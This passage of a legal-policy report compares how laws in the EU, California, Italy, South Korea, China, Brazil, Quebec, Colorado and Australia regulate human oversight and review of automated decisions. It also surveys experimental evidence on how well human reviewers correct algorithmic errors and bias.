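Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded few items per hour. A manager opens the scanner log, sees the same low numbers and corroborates the recommendation. The log doesn't show that a broken conveyor belt held the worker up. The manager would have learned this by talking to a colleague, but the law treats that conversation as optional. Checking the log would catch a wrong calculation or a mix-up between two employees, but it wouldn't reveal a fact the system never recorded.

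The law also doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to be competent or trained. But it gives the reviewer's conclusion unusual force, because an employer can't use an output that the reviewer has rejected. Under the AI Act, the overseer must be able to override an output, but Article 14 doesn't expressly stop a manager from reinstating it.

Employees can prove their case more easily than under most such laws. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show that it didn't rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. "Primarily" is undefined, so employers will probably argue that the output was only one of several factors.

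Legislators weakened some other protections. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee", and dropped most references to deactivation. Drivers for apps such as Uber may therefore have no protection unless they legally count as employees. A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects employees from algorithmic management.

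### Italy's void decisions

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 has been in force since 23 October, more than a year before the AI Act's duties begin. Article 41 prohibits employers from basing a final decision about hiring, dismissal or a change in employment solely on automated processing. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) notes that the prohibition covers disciplinary measures and performance assessments, and that an employee can't waive the protection by consenting.

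The final decision belongs to a person with "effective and autonomous" power to make it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* advises that this person should be able to understand the information behind the output, consider the employee's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. Employees can also ask a person at the company to explain the decision, how AI contributed to it and what the main parameters were.

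Article 22 already prohibits many such decisions. Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, a commentary for the Italian labour-research association ADAPT, explains that the decree mainly removes the contract exception for the final decisions in Article 41. Dagnino also reads the ban as limited to certain high-risk systems and to employers, so it may not help self-employed platform workers.

Recruitment is the largest omission. Searching for and selecting candidates doesn't count as a final decision, even if it excludes someone from the next stage. Dagnino reports that this wording emerged after the draft went to parliament for an opinion, in response to requests made during parliament's inquiry. An employer that receives 500 applications could let software reject 480 without anyone reading them, and still meet Article 41's requirement for the final decision by having a manager choose whom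 to hire from the remaining 20.

The GDPR and discrimination law still protect those applicants. The AI Act will also protect them. It treats software that filters applications as high-risk, but its oversight duties don't require a person to read each application. *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), an Avvenire article based on the views of the employment lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano, leaves it unclear whether applicants have the decree's right to an explanation.

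### Who must prove what, and what a breach costs

| Law | Whom it binds | What the person must be able to do | Likely proof of compliance | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Understand, notice automation bias, interpret, override and stop | System design, training records, time stamps and expert testimony | Fines |
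| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Published impact assessment and training records | Internal measures by the Treasury Board |
| California's SB 947 | Private and public employers | Corroborate or reject the output | Record of the corroboration, which the employer must produce | $500 per violation, and possible court orders |
| Italy's Decree 179, Article 41 | Employers | Make the decision with effective and autonomous power | Record of who decided and how | The decision is void |

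The AI Act has the most detailed list of the abilities an overseer needs, but an office would probably prove compliance mostly with records about the system and the training, which it can produce without showing that anyone thought about a particular claimant. In California and Italy, the dispute is about a particular decision. Di Stefano says that in Italy a human signature under the algorithm's decision won't be enough, and the company will have to show a real process with defined roles. A written reason that mentions something specific to the employee would be better evidence than a general certificate of competence, although a manager could write it after accepting the output.

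The penalties also give employers very different incentives. In California, if each uncorroborated dismissal counted as one violation, an employer with 100 would owe $50,000 in civil penalties, which may be less than a reviewer costs in a year. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can ask a court for more, including punitive damages, but the employee depends on one of them to do so.

In Italy, the same 100 people could argue that they had never validly lost their jobs. The rule therefore gives employers a much stronger reason to assign the decision to someone who really makes it. It can also help an employee whose dismissal was justified, at least until a manager examines the case and dismisses them again. The rule could face a constitutional challenge because, as Dagnino points out, the government adopted it without a specific mandate from parliament.

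Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026) reports that the Italian decree also sets fines for breaches of the AI Act's oversight duties, and that a separate decree created a criminal offence connected with high-risk AI and the omission of oversight measures.

Under EU law, a company that breaches Article 14 or 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The benefits office might therefore face no fine for assigning an untrained officer, and even a large fine wouldn't restart payments to a claimant whom the officer had wrongly refused.

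## Legal rights to refuse an automated decision or have it reviewed

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not anyone complains. Other laws give the affected person a right against an algorithmic decision, and nothing happens until that person uses it. The GDPR's right to human intervention works this way, and several countries outside the EU have written their own versions. Lawyers often call all of them "rights to review". Some do provide human review, and some provide an explanation, but there are three other forms:

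- **Refusal:** the organisation can't simply go on applying the decision to someone who rejects it.
- **Review without a human:** the organisation must reconsider the decision, but may use software to do so.
- **Disclosure:** the organisation must publish the fact that it makes such decisions.

### Refusal in South Korea and China

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets people object to a decision by a "completely automated system" that significantly affects their rights or duties. The English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* also gives them a right to an explanation. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, describes an automated decision as a final decision made without "any substantive human intervention", so the right depends on whether a person had a substantive role, much as it does under Article 22 of the GDPR.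 A lender whose employee makes the final decision using a score probably falls outside the Korean rule, even if the score would count as an automated decision under *SCHUFA*.

According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*, when someone refuses an automated decision, the organisation must choose either to stop applying it or to have a person process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason to do neither. Either option could help if software has blocked someone's account, but a rejected loan applicant needs a person to process the application again, because dropping the rejection doesn't produce a loan.

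Korea's right to refuse has wide exceptions. People can't refuse a decision if the organisation processes their data with their consent, under a law, or because a contract requires it. In these cases they have only the weaker rights. The GDPR has similar exceptions, but a company that relies on consent or a contract must still offer human intervention.

Under those weaker rights, an explanation must include the result, the main types of personal information used, how they affected the decision, and the procedure. People can also submit comments or additional information, and the organisation must consider whether to take them into account and report what it did. The decree doesn't require a human to consider the comments. The organisation has 30 days to respond and can extend this twice, by up to 30 days each time, so someone may wait up to 90 days.

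Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law is broader on paper. According to China Justice Observer, people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that materially affects their rights and interests, and can refuse to let an organisation make such a decision solely by automated means. The article has no exceptions for consent or contracts but, unlike the Korean decree, it doesn't specify what the organisation must do after a refusal.

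Wang (2026), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *China* that the Chinese law also applies to the state, because state bodies are subject to it unless it contains a special provision for them, and it contains none on automated decisions. In practice, the right has had little effect on state bodies. Wang reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

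Wang's main example of a scandal is from 2022 and involves Henan province's pandemic health-code system, which assigned people a red, yellow or green code. Officials restricted the movement of people planning to protest over a banking fraud by turning their codes red. A few low-ranking officials were demoted. Wang concludes that the law seemed more or less powerless against the state. The case is less clear as evidence about the right to refuse an automated decision, because officials chose whom to target. The decision only looked automated, so a right to have a human decide wouldn't have helped the protesters.

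### Brazil's review without a human

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions that define their credit or professional profile. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's, which requires a legal or similarly significant effect.

Brazilian legislators twice passed a requirement for human review of automated decisions, and a president removed it each time. The 2018 law guaranteed review by a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. Nazareno and Pinheiro, in an analysis for the Chamber of Deputies, note that a provisional measure, a kind of presidential decree, removed those words. Congress put the requirement in a new paragraph when it converted the measure into law, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019.

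The veto message, Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It also predicted that such review would harm credit-risk analysis and therefore the supply and price of consumer credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

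The requirement Congress had passed was more flexible than this argument implies. Under the vetoed paragraph, the data protection authority would have regulated human review, taking into account the type and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed. It could therefore have set lighter rules for a start-up than for a large bank. Cost was still a reasonable concern for lenders that make millions of small decisions, but it was a better reason to limit the requirement than to remove it.

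Brazil's Congress upheld the veto, so another machine can now conduct the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, a report by Serpro, the government's IT company. Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso* reports that critics think this makes the right to a review useless.

If a bank reviews an automated decision by running the same model on the same data, it will normally get the same answer. An automated review can still correct wrong facts, for example by accepting a claimant's payslip, but it can't address an objection to how the model weighs those facts unless the bank uses a different model for the review.

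### Human review in Quebec and Colorado

Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing. A business must tell people about the automation by the time it informs them of the decision, and must give them a way to submit comments, as the law firm Torys (2022) explains. On request, it must also tell them which personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The comments go to an employee who can review the decision.

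Section 12.1 guarantees access to someone with authority, unlike the Korean right to comment or the Brazilian right to review. But it doesn't expressly oblige that employee to reconsider the decision, so one who only reads and acknowledges a complaint may have complied.

Colorado's new law is much more precise about the review. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 in May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits.

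The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions in which an automated system's output was more than a minimal factor and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring someone. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a company can't avoid the law by having an employee approve each result.

If the outcome is adverse, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data used. They can have wrong facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

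They can then request meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider relevant and available primary evidence. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output". These requirements cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. The Colorado review is also stricter than the corroboration in California's SB 947, because the reviewer must consider available primary evidence, such as a relevant payslip, as well as the score and the log behind it.

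However, the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law doesn't define this phrase. A lender could argue that spending an hour of an employee's time on an application for a $200 loan is unreasonable. It might be right about the cost, but the applicant's need for review depends on the consequences of a refusal. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027 and could use them to settle what counts as commercially reasonable.

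Enforcement is weaker still. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people can't sue under it. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post at the department of law to implement the law in the 2026–27 fiscal year.

A court order currently prevents even this limited enforcement. The AI company xAI had challenged the earlier act, and the federal government joined the case in April 2026. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order of 27 April bars the attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations of the old act or its replacement. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI has 28 days to file once Colorado adopts its final regulations. If Colorado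 adopts them on 1 January 2027 and xAI uses all 28 days, the order will cover violations until at least 12 February, and longer if the judge needs time to rule.

Companies must still comply with the law from January, since the order doesn't invalidate it. But a company that ignores a request for review that month may never be penalized under the law, because the order's protection depends on when the violation happens.

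### Explanation and disclosure

A claimant who has only a right to an explanation can't make anyone reconsider a decision, but the explanation may help them judge whether to seek a review. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Douglas (2025), *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*.

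Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Like Colorado's law, it applies even if a human made the final decision. It doesn't apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where EU law already provides the same right. Douglas lists it among the provisions on both human intervention and explanation, but the wording he quotes covers only explanation.

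The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun and Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had made the assessment.

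The court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national law can't exclude the right in every case that involves a trade secret.

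Douglas doubts that explanations of complex models are reliable. If a model is too complicated to follow step by step, engineers approximate its reasoning, and nobody can guarantee that the approximation is accurate. He would therefore limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret.

The ruling partly answers Douglas's objection. If a claimant asks what would have happened had their wages arrived in two payments, the office can change that entry and run the model again. The result is exact even for a complicated model, as long as the office changes everything that would have been different. But the claimant learns only that the timing of the wages mattered, not why the designers let it matter. Douglas's objection is stronger against explanations presented as the model's reasons.

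Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires only disclosure of automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations subject to the Privacy Act must include information about these decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The Act's examples include granting or refusing a benefit.

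The policy must list the kinds of personal information used and the kinds of decisions involved, and distinguish decisions that a program makes alone from those it contributes to. This can help journalists and researchers find out which organisations use such systems. A claimant learns only that the office uses a program for decisions like theirs. They have no right under this duty to learn what the program did in their case or to have the case reviewed, although Australian law may provide an appeal for other reasons.

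| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person gets | Must a person reconsider the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Completely automated | Refusal (if significantly affected), explanation, consideration of comments | Only if the organisation chooses this instead of dropping the decision |
| China, Article 24 | Automated, with a material impact | Explanation, and refusal if solely automated | Not specified |
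| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated | Review, and information about the criteria on request | No |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Exclusively automated | Notice, reasons on request, a chance to comment | An employee must be able to, but has no express duty |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Materially influenced by a system, with an adverse outcome | Notice, correction of facts, human review | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
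| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system | Explanation | No |
| Australia, privacy policy duty | Made by a program or with its substantial help | General information | No |

### One refused claimant under three laws

Suppose the benefits office refuses a claimant whose employer paid two months' wages at once. The model flagged the income, and the officer confirmed the flag within four minutes without phoning anyone.

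In South Korea, Article 37-2 probably wouldn't help the claimant. If the officer's confirmation counts as substantive human intervention, the decision isn't completely automated, so the article doesn't cover it. If the confirmation doesn't count, the office can point out that the article excludes automated decisions that authorities make under Korea's general law on administration. The claimant would have to use the ordinary administrative appeal, where the reviewer's powers don't depend on how the office used the model.

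Brazil's *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (Presidência da República, 2018) does cover public bodies. But the claimant would first have to establish that the decision was solely automated, and the office would answer that an officer confirmed it. If the claimant won that argument, they could learn the criteria, except for trade secrets, and request a review, though a person might never conduct it. An automated review could reverse the refusal if the program accepted payslips and corrected the dates, but it would probably repeat the mistake if the program had no field for late wages.

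Of the outcomes compared here, Colorado's would help the claimant most. The officer's four minutes wouldn't matter there, because the flag influenced the decision either way. The claimant would receive a description of the model's role within 30 days, could ask what data it had used, and could request a trained reviewer. That reviewer would have to look at the payslip, if it was available, and could overturn the refusal.

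The claimant might still not get that far. The law covers public benefits, but it imposes these duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether this includes a state agency. The duties would more clearly apply to a private contractor that ran the office. The law also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, and the office would argue that its model is one of these. The claimant could reply that the office used the flag to decide eligibility, which the law expressly covers. If the office or the contractor refused the review, the claimant could only complain to the attorney general.

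### The burden on the affected person

Like other ways of contesting a decision, these rights protect only people who object. To object, people must know about the decision, suspect a mistake, find the right form, explain the problem and wait for an answer. Those least able to do this may most need the money at stake.

Each step of the review process leaves some wrongly refused people without their benefit. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 people. If 60 of them understand the notice, half of those request a review, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors they review, 24 people get their benefit and 76 don't. Better reviewers could raise the 24 to 30 at most. The office would help more people by writing a clearer notice or making fewer mistakes.

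There are few figures on how often people use these rights. One is Wang's report that nobody has sued the Chinese government. That may be because people don't know about the right, think a lawsuit is hopeless, or have settled with the agency. A count of lawsuits also leaves out anyone who asked for an explanation or refused a decision without going to court.

Legislators can reduce the burden. Under South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act*, a representative can make the request, and the procedure must be no harder than the one the organisation used to collect the data, so a bank that takes applications on a phone can't require customers to send refusals by post. Disputes can go to a mediation committee, and a party that doesn't respond to its proposal within 15 days is treated as having accepted it. If many people have suffered similar harm, a data protection organisation can request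 collective mediation. The committee can then advise the company, though not require it, to compensate affected people who never took part. This is the most direct answer to the objection in any of these laws.

Supporters of review rights can also reply that an organisation that expects challenges has a reason to make better decisions from the start, which benefits even people who would never file one. The Brazilian veto message is indirect evidence for this, because the government assumed that human review would force companies to change how they worked.

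This incentive grows with the number of people who request a review. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 2,000 claimants a year, each review costs it 40 euros, and repairing the model would cost 20,000 euros. If 5 per cent of those claimants request a review, the reviews cost 4,000 euros a year, and the office saves money in the short term by leaving the model alone. If half of them do, the reviews cost 40,000 euros, and the repair pays for itself within a year. The incentive is therefore a weak reply to the objection when few people request a review. Automated review, as in Brazil, weakens the incentive further because running the program again costs almost nothing.

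An office can also save money by discouraging requests rather than reducing errors. It could hide the form or, where the right covers only fully automated decisions, add a token human reviewer so that nobody qualifies.

Even when few people request reviews, those reviews can reveal faults in the model. At 5 per cent, the office in the example would receive 100 requests, and a manager who noticed that many of them concerned late wages could correct the model. To make this possible, the office must record why reviewers overturn decisions and pass the reasons on to whoever maintains the model. The correction would help future claimants, but it would help the 1,900 who had already lost their benefit without objecting only if the office reopened their cases. A right to review may not require this. Colorado's, for example, obliges a company to reconsider only the decision about the person who asked.

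## What experiments show about human reviewers

Colorado's trained reviewer and the AI Act's competent overseer are useful only if they correct many of an algorithm's mistakes and introduce fewer of their own. Experiments suggest that people usually fail to do this when the algorithm is better at the task than they are.

The result depends on what one compares the reviewer with. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 claims right, officers working alone get 70 right, and officers who see the model's output get 76 right. The model helps the officers, which matters to a manager considering buying it. But a legislator who requires officers to review the model's output as a safeguard has increased the number of errors from 20 to 24.

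### Predicting who will break the terms of release

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied predictions about defendants awaiting trial. They used records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released, 29.8 per cent of whom missed a court date or were arrested again before trial. They trained a model to predict this from five facts, including age and previous arrests but not race or gender. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, the model would give the violator a higher risk score about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Tools that American courts use are about as accurate.

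The 554 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants, including their race and gender, and estimated the risk of a violation in steps of 10 per cent. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate.

For each defendant, participants earned eight cents multiplied by 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 50 per cent always earned six cents, while a prediction of 0 or 100 per cent earned eight cents if right and nothing if wrong. Under this rule, people earn most on average by stating what they believe.

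Participants who saw the model's estimates still made less accurate predictions than the model. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Green and Chen measured the model's influence as (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average prediction by people who didn't see the model's estimate, t is the average by people who did, and r is the estimate. If c is 30 per cent, r is 50 per cent and t is 40 per cent, the influence is 0.5, because people moved halfway towards the model's estimate. When the model suggested a higher risk, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9 per cent more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to go above the model's estimate when the defendant was black. The model didn't use race, so these differences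 arose from the way people used its estimates.

To see whether a better screen would help, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the estimates and structuring the task, for loan applications as well as pretrial release. Almost every version made people more accurate than they were without the model. But in every version, people failed to adjust their reliance to how well the model performed, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. Some other design may do better.

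### When a person adds something

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Researchers usually consider a difference of that size small. Green's critique of oversight policies relies on earlier evidence of the same kind.

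People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options, as a reviewer does, than on those that involved creating something.

The benefits officer is therefore most likely to help with flags where they can learn something that isn't in the model's data, such as why an employer paid two months' wages at once. The evidence for having an officer look at every flag is much weaker.

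However, Vaccaro and colleagues set a demanding standard. An office often doesn't know beforehand whether its model or its officers will be more accurate, so it might reasonably keep the officers in case the model is bad. A reviewer who makes slightly more errors overall could also be worth having if they prevent the most harmful ones, but a comparison of average accuracy wouldn't show that benefit.

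### Automation bias and selective adherence

One explanation for these results is automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists, including the experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

People might defer to a person's advice as much as to an algorithm's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that examined this. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts and saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

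Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in three experiments. In all three, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, all members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

This result shows only that participants didn't give the algorithm extra weight for being an algorithm. An officer who accepts a model's flags and colleagues' tips equally readily, without checking either, would show no automation bias in this comparison but would still be a poor safeguard. The radiology study is more relevant to that problem because it measured what happened when the advice was wrong.

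The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this with stereotypes about the teachers' ethnic background, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had recently made officials more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the public in their training and work, so the comparison can't show that the scandal was the cause.

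### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran with people who hire or lend for a living.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also borrowed 100 points, which an imaginary investment turned into 300, and decided how many to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

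That summer, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Half worked in human resources and chose whom to hire for the sums, and half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. 460 participants decided without a model, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

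The professionals hardly followed the models. Even when a model graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

Reviewers didn't make better choices by ignoring the models. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), lenders who saw the generic model's grades got back an average of 110 points per loan, but would have got 120 by following its recommendations. Lenders without a model got back 109, which wasn't significantly better than choosing at random. The results for hiring were similar. The models' real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers didn't test them on a separate group of applicants.

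Without a model, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated less against men and more against Italians, and male professionals favoured men instead of women. The fair model removed the overall gender bias, but German professionals still favoured German applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of candidates they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. This may be selective adherence, but the data also fit a simpler explanation, that recommendations and preferences influence choices separately and their effects add up. Suppose a recommendation raises an applicant's chance of being chosen from 50 to 55 per cent, and a professional's own preference adds or subtracts another five points. The professional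 will follow 60 per cent of the recommendations they like and 50 per cent of those they dislike, even though every recommendation has the same effect. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without a model.

In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support this, but they don't show that reviewers make a biased model's results worse, because nobody compared the professionals' choices with what the generic model would have chosen alone. Professionals who follow a discriminatory model only 55 per cent of the time probably pass on only part of its bias and add some of their own.

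The experiment isn't reliable evidence about differences between the countries. Gaudeul and colleagues write in one place that the generic model increased bias against Italians more among Italian professionals than among German ones, and in another that it influenced Germans more. They found no significant difference between professionals in the two countries in how much they said they relied on the models, or in how fair and accurate they thought the models were.

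Even a clearer difference between the Germans and the Italians wouldn't have been good evidence about culture, because the two groups differed in other ways. About 80 per cent of the German professionals had at least a master's degree, compared with about 40 per cent of the Italians. About 29 per cent of the Germans had never used a decision-support system at work, compared with 11 per cent of the Italians. The generic model also favoured Germans in both countries, so following it meant that Germans favoured their own group and Italians favoured the other one.

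### Why the override rate doesn't measure agency

The JRC's professionals had plenty of agency by Wagner's standard of regular disagreement, because they rejected almost half of even the strongest recommendations. But they chose no better than colleagues who had no model, and the rate of disagreement doesn't measure how well reviewers choose.

Suppose the benefits model flags 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Officer A reverses 100 flags, 60 of them wrong and 40 correct. This leaves 40 wrong flags in place and adds 40 mistaken reversals, for a total of 80 errors. Officer B reverses 100 flags at random. On average, 10 of these are wrong and 90 correct, which leaves 90 wrong flags in place and adds 90 mistaken reversals, for a total of 180 errors.

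| | Officer A | Officer B | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong flags caught | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0 of 100 |
| Correct flags reversed | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 of 900 |
| Errors left | 80 | 180 | 100 |

Both officers have an override rate of 10 per cent, but A removes a fifth of the errors while B nearly doubles them. Two other rates show the difference. The catch rate is the share of wrong flags that the officer reverses, and the false reversal rate is the share of correct flags they reverse. The two rates are equal on average for an officer who reverses flags at random. The further the catch rate is above the false reversal rate, the better the officer distinguishes wrong flags from correct ones.

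Even an officer who can tell them apart may do more harm than good. If W flags are wrong and R are correct, an officer with catch rate c and false reversal rate f leaves this many errors:

W × (1 − c) + R × f

Review reduces the number of errors only if W × c is greater than R × f, which means c / f must be greater than R / W. Here there are nine correct flags for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than nine times the false reversal rate. Officer A's catch rate is 13.5 times the false reversal rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, the catch rate would have to be more than 19 times the false reversal rate. With the same two rates, Officer A would then correct 30 errors and add about 42.

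The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight. An office that gave more weight to wrongly stopped claims might prefer Officer A even in the second case.

According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether the officers judge independently. The rate alone doesn't show whether they do. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the officers could have caught every error, or they could have overridden 5 per cent of its recommendations at random.

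To calculate the two better rates, an office has to know which flags were wrong. Appeals reveal only some of them, because many wrongly refused claimants never appeal. The office could thoroughly investigate a random sample of files, including files where the officer agreed with the model. It could also add test files with known answers. The EDPS describes a similar method in X-ray screening, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells the operators whether they caught them. The benefits office's test files would also need to include correct flags, because an officer who reversed every flag would have a perfect catch rate.

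These rates are better evidence of agency than the override rate because they show whether the officer's decisions respond to the facts. But they don't show the officer's reasons, since an officer who copied a second, better program's answers could have excellent rates without thinking about a single claimant. Low rates don't prove carelessness either, because the file may lack the fact that would reveal the mistake.

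### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight rejects twelve common assumptions about algorithmic systems and the people who supervise them, and illustrates each with a case. The table adds findings from the experiments and interviews.

| Assumption | The EDPS's example | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and the crash was fatal | Untested in these experiments |
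| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks | Untested in these experiments |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong | Estimates influenced Green and Chen's participants, but grades had little effect on the JRC's professionals |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a risk tool | Partly a question of definition, which no experiment can settle |
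| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisory group couldn't change how it applied the grading algorithm | Untested in these experiments |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system, which contributed to two fatal crashes | On average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, according to Vaccaro and colleagues |
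| Reviewers have suitable means to override the system | Advisers in Polish employment offices could rarely use their power to override | Untested in these experiments |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation | The JRC's professionals saw a grade for each characteristic and chose no better |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors weren't equipped to challenge it | The JRC's generic model increased bias against Italians despite human review |
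| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a violence-risk score | Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override |
| Reviewers are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Green and Chen's participants couldn't judge their own accuracy |
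| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked under targets that rewarded volume | In interviews, the JRC's professionals put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness |

Most of the EDPS's examples are accidents or scandals, and only the studies of radiologists and clinicians are experiments. One accident or scandal is enough to refute the claim that reviewers *always* know what to do, but it doesn't show how often they don't know.

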